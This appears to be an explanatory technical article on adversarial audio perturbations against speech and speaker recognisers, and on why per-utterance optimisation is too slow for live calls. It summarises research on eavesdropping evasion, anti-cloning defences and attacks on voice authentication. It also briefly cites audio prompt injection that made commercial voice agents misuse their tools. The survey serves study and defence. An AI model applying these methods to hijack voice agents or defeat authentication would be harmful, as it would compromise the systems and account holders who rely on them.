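# Adversarial audio on live calls: why iterative optimisation is too slow, and what real-time perturbation would require

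## What is an adversarial perturbation to speech, and who would want one on a live call?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning system process it wrongly, while a person notices little or nothing. Most early research concerned images, where slight changes to the pixels could make a classifier mistake one object for another. Speech systems have the same weakness. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took 100 recorded sentences, picked ten wrong transcriptions for each at random, and altered the recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, produced every wrong transcription exactly. The altered recordings sounded almost identical to the originals.

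Carlini and Wagner worked on finished recordings. On a phone or video call, the words leave the device while the speaker is still talking, and nobody can alter a sentence the other side has already received. Yet calls are where many people would most like to use a perturbation. Some callers do not want a machine to transcribe or identify them. Others want to confuse an automated scammer, and a few want to get past a bank's voice check.

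### Audio as numbers, and three machines that process it

A device records speech by measuring the microphone signal at regular intervals, and each measurement is called a sample. Speech researchers usually work with 16,000 samples a second, and Carlini and Wagner store each one as a 16-bit whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. A five-second sentence is then a list of 80,000 numbers, or 40,000 in traditional telephone speech.

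A single sample is too short to reveal anything about a word, so speech systems divide the list of samples into frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and calculate how much energy each frame contains at each frequency. DeepSpeech uses one frame for every 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples. *VoiceBlock* (O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues, 2022) uses frames of 256 samples that overlap by half, so a new one begins every 8 milliseconds.

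A perturbation's target system, the machine it misleads, is usually one of three kinds. A speech recogniser extracts features from the frames, maps them to characters or pieces of words, and assembles those into a transcript. A speaker recogniser compares voices, regardless of the words spoken. It uses a neural network to condense each utterance into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Two utterances by the same person should have embeddings that lie close together. A bank can check whether a caller's embedding is close enough to the account holder's, and an intelligence agency can search a database for the nearest match.

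The third kind, a voice-cloning model, takes a sample of somebody's voice and generates new speech in that voice, either from typed text or by converting another person's speech. *Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some current models can do this from a single sample.

### The perturbation and its size limit

Let x be the list of speech samples and δ (delta) an equally long list of changes. The altered speech is x′ = x + δ, and a limit, ε, keeps δ small. The limit can apply to the largest change to any one sample. On the 16-bit scale, a limit of 300 then lets each sample change by at most about one per cent of its largest possible value. The limit can instead apply to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a few big changes if the rest are small. Without a limit, anyone could mislead a recogniser simply by swapping in a different recording.

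Neither definition matches hearing very well. A change that is inaudible under a loud vowel may be obvious in the pause after it. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) therefore uses a model of what people can hear to set a separate limit for each frequency. Some designs alter the speech without starting from an added δ. O'Reilly and colleagues filter the voice, turning some frequencies up and others down many times a second. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) change a compressed internal representation of the speech and then rebuild the audio from it. These still count as perturbations, with δ as the difference between the input and output audio.

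A targeted perturbation has to produce a particular wrong output, such as a chosen sentence or another person's identity, while an untargeted one only has to make the output wrong. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted perturbations usually uninteresting in audio, because an attacker gains little when "sentence" comes out as "sentense". That is reasonable for an attacker who wants a device to carry out a command, but much less so for someone hiding a conversation, who only needs the transcript to be useless. Jin and colleagues therefore settle for untargeted errors. Their formal condition is that the output differ from the correct transcript, which one misspelt word would satisfy, so the amount of error also matters.

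In a white-box setting, the person making the perturbation knows the target system's structure and parameters and can calculate how changing each audio sample affects its output. In a black-box setting, they lack this information, but they can send the system many trial recordings and observe its outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer, which means that a perturbation made with one model also works against another. Callers hiding from an eavesdropper cannot run trials. Jin and colleagues assume that the user never sees any output from the eavesdropper's recogniser and does not know which recogniser it is.

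Where the change happens also matters. An in-path system runs inside the caller's device, between the microphone and the network, so it can alter the speech itself and delay it briefly. An over-the-air system plays the perturbation from a loudspeaker, so it can add sound to the speech in the room but can't change or delay the speech itself. The filter of O'Reilly and colleagues must be in-path because it has to act on the voice before anyone else receives it. The literature also uses the term "over-the-line" for tests that deliver the altered audio to the target system digitally, which may not involve a telephone network.

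### Measuring the damage and the noise

The usual score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and the transcript has two wrong words, omits one and adds one, the WER is 40%. It can exceed 100%. Jin and colleagues illustrate their system with a speaker who says "Hi, I am Alice" and a transcript that reads "The bottom of the wall". The transcript replaces all four words and adds a fifth, so the WER is 5/4, or 125%.

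Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation, where energy is the sum of the squared samples. In decibels, it is ten times the base-10 logarithm of speech energy divided by perturbation energy, so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. The perturbation has the same energy as the speech at 0 dB, one hundredth as much at 20 dB, and one thousandth as much at 30 dB. Amplitude scales with the square root of energy, so at 20 dB the perturbation's samples are still about a tenth the size of the speech's, and a steady hiss at that level is easy to hear.

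Carlini and Wagner report loudness differently, as a negative number that compares the largest sample in the perturbation with the largest in the speech. Perturbations from their first method averaged −31 dB, which means a peak about one thirty-fifth as high as that of the speech. Flipping the sign does not turn this figure into an SNR, and converting between the two requires the recordings.

A protective perturbation has to make speech hard for a machine to recognise while keeping it clear to people, and neither WER nor SNR measures how clear it is to people. Jin and colleagues complain that most earlier methods left noise harsh enough to make the words hard for human listeners to follow, which gives the caller no advantage over ordinary loud noise.

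### Loss, gradient and CTC

Finding a good δ requires a way to compare candidates. A loss function provides one by reducing the system's output to a single number, which is lower when the output is closer to what the person running the search wants. For each sample in the recording, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that sample rose slightly. Per-utterance optimisation adjusts all the samples in the directions that lower the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. It starts afresh for each recording and typically takes longer than the speech lasts.

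The usual loss for speech recognisers is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which developers also use to train them. The network gives a set of character probabilities for every frame, and there are many more frames than letters, but a transcript doesn't show which frames belong to which letter. CTC therefore sums over every possible alignment. It adds a blank symbol to the alphabet and reads a string of frame labels by first merging repeats and then deleting blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb".

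Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. Three alignments produce the text "a": "a, a" with probability 0.36, "a, blank" with 0.24 and "blank, a" with 0.24. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of their total, 0.84. That is about 0.17, which is low because "a" is already the most likely transcript. An empty transcript needs two blanks, which have a probability of 0.16 and give a loss of about 1.83. Someone who wanted to hide the letter would adjust the audio samples to reduce the loss for the empty transcript. Carlini and Wagner did something similar with whole sentences and got DeepSpeech to return an empty transcript for speech.

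Some recognisers work differently, and for those Jin and colleagues switch to cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for each correct piece of text in turn.

### Who controls the audio, and which machine is to fail

In the simplest use, the speaker wants the listener to understand every word and a transcription system between them to get the words wrong. Jin and colleagues imagine an eavesdropper who takes call audio from the servers of companies or government agencies and runs a speech recogniser over it in bulk. In their design, software on the speaker's device or in the cloud alters the audio and passes it on through a virtual microphone, which the calling application treats like a real one. Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020), in *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, tried only to disrupt the sorting in an assumed surveillance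 system that classifies internet calls by topic and sends the suspicious ones to a human agent. A microcontroller, acting as an external microphone, added the perturbation before the audio reached the computer.

Other callers care more about hiding their identity than their words. O'Reilly and colleagues consider an organisation that holds a large database of voices and wants to identify a caller or find everything else that caller has said. Again the speaker controls the audio, but the target is a speaker recogniser. The change succeeds if a set percentage of the other voices in the database then match the caller more closely than the caller's own earlier recordings do. The caller's friends should still recognise the voice. *For Human Ears Only* (Shahid and Roy, 2025) describes a microphone module that obscures both the speaker's identity and the words from recognisers. According to the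 University of Maryland's *New AI Tool Fights Back Against Speech Eavesdropping*, the module works at the firmware or driver level, so it alters the voice before the operating system receives it.

The US government has sought something similar. ODNI's *IARPA Developing New Methods to Anonymize Speech* (2024), a release from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced a research programme to disguise spontaneous speech in near real time. IARPA's *Creatively Using ARTS to Modify Speech and Protect Privacy* names protesters and intelligence community staff as people who might need it. But anonymisation can mean replacing the voice altogether, so that even a friend on the call wouldn't recognise the speaker. The programme is therefore better evidence that people want to be unidentifiable on calls than that they want perturbations in particular.

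When the aim is to prevent voice cloning, the speaker still controls the audio, but the target is a cloning model that an impostor will run later. In *Silence-the-Mimic* the impostor collects recordings that the victim has published, and the protection succeeds if a speaker recogniser does not match the cloned voice to the real one. Whether the clone would fool a person who knows the victim is a separate question. Feng and colleagues make much the same assumption about where the recordings come from. Their method is fast, and they describe it as real-time, but their impostor has no access to live speech, and their speaker can treat a recording before posting it. On a call, the impostor may be the person at the other end, recording, so the speaker cannot treat the audio in advance.

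In an automated scam call, the machine is itself a party to the call. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) reports that language models with a voice interface could carry out the steps of common telephone frauds, though the experiments did not include persuading a victim. The person who answers the phone controls their own voice and would want the agent to misunderstand it, whether the agent uses a separate speech recogniser or a model that takes in audio directly. One mistake would probably not be enough, because the agents in those experiments could try again after a victim gave them faulty information, so a perturbation would have to keep working throughout the call.

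Attackers can use the same methods against voice systems that other people depend on. Kassis and Hengartner describe voice authentication in bank transactions and call centres, where a caller must pass both a speaker recogniser and a system that tries to tell live human speech from fakes. The attacker controls the audio, and the attack is targeted because the recogniser must match the voice to a particular customer. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats such perturbations as a threat distinct from replayed recordings and synthetic voices, although an attacker could add a perturbation to either. Voice assistants and agents are targets too. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) found that audio prepared on openly available models could make commercial voice agents misuse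 the tools connected to them.

### Three measures of time

All of these uses have to work in real time, which can mean several things. A method must first wait for the input it needs, which is called algorithmic delay, and the processor then takes some computing time to handle that input. *Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement* (2025), which concerns cleaning up noisy speech, defines algorithmic delay as the delay that would remain on infinitely fast hardware. For example, a method that needs to examine the next 200 milliseconds of speech before it alters the present moment must wait those 200 milliseconds on any processor.

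The real-time factor is computing time divided by the duration of the audio processed. The largest speech-cleaning model in *One Model, Many Latencies* (Fu, Chao and colleagues, 2026) is too slow for real time because it needs about 25 milliseconds of computing for every 20 milliseconds of new audio, a factor of 1.25. It falls 5 milliseconds further behind at each step, so if the audio queues, the system is 15 seconds behind after a minute. Some papers invert the ratio. In *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), a factor of 10 means ten times faster than real time, whereas under the more common definition it would mean ten times slower.

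A real-time factor below 1 means only that the system processes audio at least as fast as it arrives; the output can still be late. *DarkStream* (Quamer and Gutierrez-Osuna, 2025) presents a voice anonymiser and tests one version with a 280-millisecond lookahead. That version had a real-time factor of 0.005, which would mean 0.3 milliseconds of computing for each 60-millisecond chunk of speech, but the altered voice came out about 323 milliseconds late, with nearly all of the delay spent waiting for audio.

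The 0.005 figure makes the anonymiser look faster than it would be on a live call. Quamer and Gutierrez-Osuna measured it by giving the model whole recordings, and Fu and colleagues warn that this lets a graphics processor handle many frames at once, which a live stream does not allow. With no look-ahead, the same anonymiser had a delay of 84 milliseconds on 60-millisecond chunks. Subtracting the length of the chunk leaves about 24 milliseconds of computing time, a streaming factor of roughly 0.4, which is about eighty times the published figure but still fast enough for a live call.

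Per-utterance optimisation is poorly suited to live calls. Carlini and Wagner's method adjusts all the samples of a recording together, so it cannot start until the recording is complete. For a six-second sentence, computing could not begin until about six seconds after the speaker started talking.

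## Why does optimising a perturbation take longer than the speech it covers?

The search can start once the six-second sentence is over. Its steps must run one after another because each starts from the perturbation the previous one produced.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the simplest version of this search. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that it is the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. Speech researchers soon adopted it and still use it. For example, *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) runs PGD for up to 700 steps on each utterance.

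Suppose a caller only wants the transcript to be wrong. PGD then raises the recogniser's training loss for the correct transcript, y, while no sample may change by more than ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The search usually starts from small random values of δ. In the forward pass, the recogniser splits x + δ into frames and calculates the character probabilities and the loss. The backward pass works back through the same calculations from the loss to the audio to get the gradient, g. For two seconds of speech, g has 32,000 numbers, one per sample.

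The update then moves every sample a fixed distance, η (eta), in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection pulls back any change that has gone over the limit. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general formula. With a limit on each sample, it becomes

new δ = clip(δ + η · sign(g), −ε, ε)

Suppose each sample can change by at most 300 on the 16-bit scale, in steps of 60. A sample that has already changed by 270 and has a positive gradient would go to 330, so the program clips the change to 300. A neighbouring sample that has changed by −40 and has a negative gradient moves to −100. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a sample that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, used the same ratio of step to limit in their tests of PGD on speech.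 They took ten steps, each a fifth of the limit, which is just enough to move a sample from one end of its permitted range to the other.

One large step would be much quicker, but the gradient describes the loss only close to the current audio. Carlini and Wagner tried a single-step method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), on DeepSpeech. At first the loss fell faster than it did along the path to a perturbation known to work, but it then levelled off well above the value needed to produce the target sentence. They attributed this to the feature calculation and the many layers of recurrent computation, which together make the loss a very non-linear function of the audio. A single step could still cause untargeted errors, though optimisation caused them with a quieter perturbation.

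DeepSpeech's recurrent design also slows down each pass. The model carries a state from one frame to the next, so it can't finish frame 50 before frame 49. For two seconds of speech, it processes 100 frames in order on the forward pass and the same 100 in reverse on the backward pass. Graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once, and they can do fewer at once when each step depends on the previous one.

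### What the Carlini–Wagner attack adds

PGD accepts any perturbation within the limit. Carlini and Wagner wanted an exact sentence, and the quietest perturbation that would produce it. Gradient descent cannot solve that problem as stated, because a transcript either matches the target or doesn't, and a yes-or-no condition has no slope to follow. They replaced the condition with a loss and minimised a sum:

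minimise Σ δᵢ² + c · L(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ no higher than τ

L is now the CTC loss for the target sentence, t. The constant c sets the importance of the transcript relative to the loudness, and τ (tau) limits the loudest sample. Every iteration still consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. Adam, a standard optimiser, computes the update, using running averages of past gradients to adjust the step for each sample.

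The limit τ starts high. Each time the transcript matches, the program lowers τ and continues from the current perturbation. It repeats this until it finds no solution, up to a maximum of 5,000 iterations. The search can therefore continue long after the transcript first matches.

A second search can follow to make the perturbation quieter. If the target is "ABCD" and the network already reads "ABCX", lowering the CTC loss also makes the "A" more like an "A", even though the network already reads it correctly. Carlini and Wagner therefore held the alignment from the first search fixed and optimised again with a loss that stops rewarding a character once it is the most likely one in its frame. This lowered the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB. They could guarantee the result only against a recogniser that picks the most likely character in every frame, not one that compares several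 candidate transcripts.

The search time depends heavily on the goal. Carlini and Wagner needed 20,000 iterations to get classical music transcribed as a chosen sentence. Getting speech transcribed as silence was easier than getting it transcribed as different words, and perturbations below −45 dB were enough. A caller who wants an empty or garbled transcript has an easier problem than an attacker who wants a particular command.

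### What the steps add up to

For either method, the cost is roughly

computing time ≈ restarts × steps × (forward pass + backward pass)

A restart runs the search again from a different random starting point, in case the first attempt got stuck. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, and its own method adds another forward pass to every step. In *WITCHcraft* (2019), Chiang, Geiping and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation of restarts by randomly varying the step size within a single run. On two standard sets of small images, this beat ordinary PGD without additional computation. The method removes the first factor in the formula and leaves the other two unchanged.

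Making the perturbation hard to hear takes longer mostly because it requires more optimisation steps. *Silence-the-Mimic* reports a test of AntiFake, an earlier defence against voice cloning that weighs sound quality against protection in its loss. Against a cloning model called QuickVC, 80 steps took 3.1 seconds per utterance, and one speaker recogniser rejected 92% of the clones. With 1,000 steps, the time rose to 42.6 seconds and predicted sound quality improved from 2.9 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, but the recogniser rejected only 51% of the clones. Hand-tuned weights in the loss may account for part of the difference between the two runs.

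An over-the-air attack also needs simulated rooms, because the attacker can't know in advance how the real room will echo. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, generated more than 700 virtual rooms with different walls and different positions for the loudspeaker and microphone. Each optimisation step passed the audio through all of them, ran each version through the recogniser, and added up the losses. With no limit on audibility, a perturbation took 0.3 hours without the rooms and an hour with them. Adding a mild penalty for audible noise raised that hour to 11.5 hours.

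Protopopov wanted a much stronger audibility penalty, but abandoned the attempt when 10,000 iterations took just over two days. That is about 17 seconds per iteration, or roughly 25 milliseconds per room. Each room took little time because a graphics processor can handle many of them together. Strengthening the penalty made the optimisation slow because the number of iterations grew exponentially with the penalty's strength.

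Optimisation time also depends on the models used. In a black-box setting, a program may optimise on several substitute models, called surrogates, to improve the chance of transfer. *Silence-the-Mimic* used three for a test on a commercial cloning service. If a program optimises against three models together, each step needs three forward and three backward passes. A smaller surrogate requires less computation. *SafeSpeech* (2025) used a lightweight speech generator and needed a lead time of about 14 seconds, compared with about 300 seconds for an earlier defence called VSMask. Both figures measure preparation before continuous protection begins, so this delay does not recur with every sentence.

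### Searching without gradients

In a black-box setting, the attacker can't run a backward pass to compute the gradient. If the target system reveals its confidence scores, a program can estimate the gradient by changing the audio slightly and measuring how the scores change. Testing every sample of a one-second clip separately would take 16,000 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods use a rougher estimate from fewer random changes. According to *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019), gradient-free searches usually need hundreds or thousands of calls to the model.

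Many commercial recognisers return only the final text, which makes optimisation harder. The program must then search for the boundary where one transcript changes to another, and that boundary is hard to find in speech recognisers. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrated this by comparing an image service with a speech service. The image service labelled a blend of a cat and a dog as a cat with 89% confidence, but the speech service returned nothing for a blend of "stop" and "backward", leaving no indication of which direction to search next. In the same study, a search that started from random noise never succeeded on either of two versions of DeepSpeech.

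Guo and colleagues started from fragments of speech sounds, which the recognisers were less likely to reject. They needed about 1,500 queries for a targeted perturbation, compared with about 30,000 for an earlier method that also used only the recognisers' text output. White-box attacks needed about 1,000 gradient steps. The new method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 100% for the earlier method and the white-box attacks. Untargeted perturbations took about 300 queries.

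Querying a remote service also means waiting for a reply. Across the four commercial services that Guo and colleagues tested, the wait ranged from 0.29 to 26 seconds, even for one-second clips. With the fastest service, an untargeted perturbation took 1.7 minutes and a targeted one 9.7 minutes. With the slowest, a targeted one took about nine hours. Guo and colleagues could still describe an attack that takes minutes as practical because their attacker prepares the perturbation from a recording of a short command and plays it when the victim next says the same thing, whereas callers in conversation seldom repeat themselves in this way.

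### Published times

Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour to compute one perturbation on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. If the search used all 5,000 iterations, each took about 0.7 seconds. Gong and colleagues still cited the one-hour figure in 2019. Carlini and Wagner cut the average to a few minutes per recording by processing ten together, but that average understates the delay on a call, because the first recording in a batch has to wait for the whole batch.

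The method can also take far less than an hour. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FAAG*, ran the same attack on 100 short recordings with one TITAN Xp card, stopping at 1,000 iterations. The set took 71 minutes, or about 43 seconds per recording. That is more than eighty times faster, and running fewer iterations explains a fivefold speedup at most. Batching and a different version of DeepSpeech may account for some of the rest.

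Chiquier and colleagues found that ten steps of PGD on two seconds of speech took 3.13 seconds, averaged over 200 runs on a processor they do not name. The real-time factor is 3.13 / 2, or about 1.6. A system that worked through a call in two-second pieces would fall 1.13 seconds further behind with each one, and would be about 34 seconds behind after a minute of audio.

A single step took about 0.31 seconds, as long as nearly 16 audio frames of 20 milliseconds. The step covered all 100 frames in the two seconds of audio, so it averaged about 3 milliseconds per frame. But a system that must send each frame before the next arrives could not finish even one such step in time.

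*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, run on RTX 5000 Ada and A10 graphics processors. In one task, the target system had to recognise one-second spoken commands, and in another it had to verify speakers from recordings of people reading aloud.

| Source | Search and task | Steps | Hardware | Computing time |
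|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Carlini–Wagner, chosen sentence | up to 5,000 | GTX 1080 Ti | about 1 hour |
| Chiquier and colleagues | PGD, 2 s of speech | 10 | not named | 3.13 s |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | PGD, 1 s command | 10 | RTX 5000 Ada, A10 | 2.49 s |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner, 1 s command | 50 | RTX 5000 Ada, A10 | 13.27 s |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | PGD, speaker verification | 10 | RTX 5000 Ada, A10 | 1.98 s |
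| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner, speaker verification | 50 | RTX 5000 Ada, A10 | 66.20 s |

The run-time formula works well on the spoken commands, where Carlini–Wagner used five times as many steps as PGD and took 5.3 times as long. It fails on speaker verification, where the same fivefold increase in steps took 33 times as long because each Carlini–Wagner step took almost seven times as long as a PGD step. Step counts alone are therefore a poor guide to run time when the methods differ.

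Cutting the search short makes it less reliable. On the commands, a single FGSM step took 0.95 seconds, just within real time, but caused an error in only 9% of cases, compared with 46% for PGD and 78% for Carlini–Wagner. Producing a chosen wrong command was harder, with success rates of 4% for FGSM, 13% for PGD and 66% for Carlini–Wagner. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner for only 50 steps, a hundredth of the original maximum of 5,000. At the same speed, the full 5,000 would take about 22 minutes for one second of speech.

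Some iterative searches, however, take less time than the audio they cover. On ten-second recordings of city scenes, the same PGD attack took 6.55 seconds, a real-time factor of about 0.66, and made the classifier name the wrong kind of scene 92% of the time. That classifier labels background sound and does not transcribe words. The speaker verification attack could also be faster than real time. PGD took 1.98 seconds, which would give a factor of 0.4 if the recordings lasted five seconds. It avoided a correct match in 99.6% of cases but passed as a chosen speaker in only 12%.

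For voice-cloning defences, the published figures conflict. Feng and colleagues give real-time factors of 28.2 for AntiFake, 1.86 for POP and 0.45 for VoiceGuard. A factor of 0.45 would make VoiceGuard more than fast enough, but *Silence-the-Mimic* timed it at between 31 and 156 seconds per utterance. On QuickVC it took 80 seconds, which at a factor of 0.45 would correspond to almost three minutes of speech, yet the test utterances were single sentences read aloud, from the VCTK collection. The slower figures are the safer guide because they come with a step count (4,500) and a separate time for each cloning model.

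### Two attempts to shorten the search

FAAG, short for Fast Adversarial Audio Generation, saves time by changing only the opening of a recording. Miao and colleagues first run the clean audio through DeepSpeech to calculate the number of frames per character. For example, a three-second recording with 150 frames and a 40-character transcript has 3.75 frames per character. A target phrase of 15 characters plus two spaces then needs about 64 frames, or the first 1.3 seconds. The program runs the Carlini–Wagner search on that part and joins the rest back on unchanged.

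In the main test, the altered part averaged 46% of the recording. Optimising perturbations for the 100 recordings took 26 minutes instead of 71, or about 16 seconds each, and the share of correct characters in the target phrase stayed at around 90%. Without a graphics processor, ten perturbations took 26 minutes. The same shortcut cut the time for another team's over-the-air attack from 30 minutes to 21.

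Sixteen seconds is still far too long. The recordings came from TIMIT, whose sentences typically last about three seconds, so the real-time factor is around 5, even though the perturbation covers less than half the speech. FAAG also suits attackers much better than people protecting a conversation, because the recogniser can still transcribe the unaltered speech. The attacker can't easily move the altered part, since the success rate stayed below 25% when it was at the end of a recording and the attack did not work when it was in the middle. When Miao and colleagues put a clean recording before the altered one, the target phrase disappeared from the transcript, which is a problem on a call because there is nearly always earlier speech.

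*Silence-the-Mimic* comes much closer. Its headline speed-up is 45.3 times over VoiceGuard on QuickVC, at 1.76 seconds per utterance instead of 79.72. Nearly all of that comes from taking 80 steps instead of 4,500. Each step was slightly slower, at 22 milliseconds against 18. When *Silence-the-Mimic* and AntiFake both ran for 80 steps, the average speed-up was only 1.59 times.

The method can stop so early because its loss does not have to balance sound quality against protection. It calculates the limits of audibility once, at the start, and after every step it clamps any frequency that exceeds them, much as PGD does with its size limit. Stopping early mostly did not weaken protection. One speaker recogniser rejected 99.6% of the clones made by QuickVC, compared with 97.8% for VoiceGuard. For clones made by FreeVC, another cloning model, the figures were 98.8% and 84.4%. On TriAAN-VC, the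 hardest of the four models, the method was slightly behind VoiceGuard, at 65.6% against 67.6%.

The search took 1.02 to 3.96 seconds per utterance on an A100, a data-centre processor that few callers have. If the sentences lasted three seconds on average, the real-time factors would be about 0.3 to 1.3, and the search would keep pace with speech for three of the four cloning models. It would still delay a call, because the program calculates its audibility limits and the speaker's embedding from the complete utterance. With FreeVC as the target, the listener would hear the first word of a three-second sentence about five seconds after the caller said it.

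## Would a faster computer make optimisation work on a live call?

Only about two of those five seconds are computing time. The other three pass while the caller finishes the sentence. A faster processor could cut the computing time to almost nothing, but it would not shorten the three-second wait for the caller.

### How much of the computing time has already gone

Newer figures suggest the ten-step search that took Chiquier and colleagues 3.13 seconds could now run much faster. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) timed Wav2Vec 2.0, a newer recogniser than DeepSpeech, on an A100. A forward pass took 5.9 milliseconds on average with either one or four seconds of speech.

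PGD was not timed, but its speed can be roughly estimated. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which took 5.9 milliseconds, so one step would take about 18 milliseconds and ten steps about 0.18 seconds. On two seconds of speech, that is a real-time factor of about 0.09. Part of the improvement comes from the recogniser, Wav2Vec 2.0, which does not have to process the frames in order. Shortening the audio would not help much, because most of the forward pass time is the fixed overhead of starting a job on the graphics processor.

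A caller with access to a data-centre processor could probably run a short PGD search faster than people talk. But the perturbation would still come too late, because the other side would already have heard the two seconds of speech it was made for.

### What a perturbation can depend on

Gong and colleagues wrote this second obstacle as a constraint. Number the speech samples x₁, x₂ and so on, and let rₜ be the perturbation at sample t. Then

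rₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ₋d₋₁)

Here g is whatever procedure computes the perturbation, and d is the delay, in samples, caused by processing the audio and emitting the result. The perturbation is zero for the first d + 1 samples because g has no audio to work from yet.

If computing takes 3.13 seconds, d is about 50,000 samples, and the perturbation ten seconds into a call can depend only on the first 6.9 seconds of speech. If computing takes 0.18 seconds, it can depend on the first 9.8 seconds. On an infinitely fast processor, d is zero and the perturbation can depend on every sample up to t − 1, but still not on sample t, which it has to alter.

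Real systems do not reduce d to zero. To do so at 48,000 samples a second, the processor would have to finish in about 20 microseconds, before the next sample arrived. Gong and colleagues therefore compute in blocks. Their generator, which disrupts one-word voice commands, updates every 10 milliseconds, so d is at least 160 samples.

As a word is spoken on a live stream, the attacker learns more of it but has less of it left to perturb. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with one attempt in which their generator had five short bursts of noise to place within a one-second command. Its estimate of the best moments settled only about halfway through the speech, when it had already emitted three bursts.

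They compare this to a trader who tries to mislead an automated trading system. The system bases its decision on both last week's prices and tomorrow's, but the trader can move only tomorrow's.

### The same search with and without the future

Chiquier and colleagues measured how much the missing speech weakens the attack. They used audiobook readings from LibriSpeech and limited the change in each sample to 0.8% of the speech's peak. In the offline version, they ran ten-step PGD on a complete recording and added the perturbation to that recording. In the online version, they ran the same search on a window of past speech and added the result to the speech that followed.

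The experiment did not count the online version's 3.13 seconds of computing time, as if it ran on an infinitely fast processor. The gap between the two versions therefore comes from the missing speech, not from slow hardware.

| Perturbation | WER, DeepSpeech | WER, Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| White noise, same size limit | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| White noise, about six times the limit | 28.4% | 22.0% |
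| Online PGD | 20.5% | 44.4% |
| Offline PGD | 100.9% | 94.5% |

On DeepSpeech, offline PGD added 89.6 percentage points to the word error rate and online PGD added 9.2, a loss of about nine-tenths of the effect. White noise at six times the amplitude would have done more damage than online PGD. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, fell even more steeply, from 68.4% offline to 7.8% online, compared with 3.6% for clean speech.

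Online PGD worked better against Wav2Vec 2.0 than against DeepSpeech. It added about 41 points, nearly half of what offline PGD added and far more than white noise at the same level. The search used the target system's own gradients for both recognisers, so a difference in access does not explain the contrast. A perturbation computed for past speech evidently still disrupts Wav2Vec 2.0 later on, and Chiquier and colleagues do not explain why. Their DeepSpeech figures are good evidence that instant computation alone is not enough, but they do not show that a late perturbation would have so little effect on every recogniser.

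### Why a perturbation goes stale

Suppose PGD has moved every sample by the full limit, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. For small changes, the loss then rises by about

ε · Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient at sample i. No term is negative, so tens of thousands of tiny effects add up. Now add the same perturbation to the next stretch of speech, which has a different gradient, g′. The change in the loss becomes

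ε · Σ g′ᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

A term raises the loss only where the old and new gradients have the same sign. If the signs match on half the samples, as they would by chance, the terms roughly cancel. If they match on 55% and all the gradients are equally large, 55% of the terms raise the loss and 45% lower it, which leaves a tenth of the original effect. The perturbation is exactly as loud as before in both cases. The formula holds only near the clean audio, and ten steps of PGD go somewhat further than that, so it explains the direction of the DeepSpeech result better than its exact size.

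The signs can differ at many points in speech. A vowel has most of its energy in a few fairly low frequency bands, while an "s" is mostly high-frequency hiss, so noise that fills the gap between two bands of a vowel may do nothing to the "s" that follows. Timing matters even within a long, steady vowel. Suppose part of a perturbation cancels some of the vowel's energy at 500 Hz, where one cycle lasts 2 milliseconds. If the perturbation arrives 1 millisecond (16 samples at 16 kHz) out of step with the voice, it strengthens that component instead.

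Chiquier and colleagues also swapped perturbations between recordings of different speakers, repeating or trimming each one to fit. The perturbations came from their predictor, which is trained to produce a pattern that suits many possible continuations, so they should depend less on the exact sound than PGD perturbations do. Even so, the WER on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0% after the swap. About a third of the added error remained, so part of the damage did not depend on who was speaking or what they said.

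### Full, partial and no information

Xie and colleagues classify perturbation methods by how much of the utterance they can use. PGD on a finished recording has full information, which they call "perfect". A universal perturbation, computed in advance and added to any speech, has none, which they call "hidden". A method with partial information uses the speech up to a cut-off, called the causal barrier, takes some time to compute, and then perturbs a window of later speech. In their tests, the barrier came after one to four seconds, the computing delay was zero, half a second or one second, and the window lasted three seconds.

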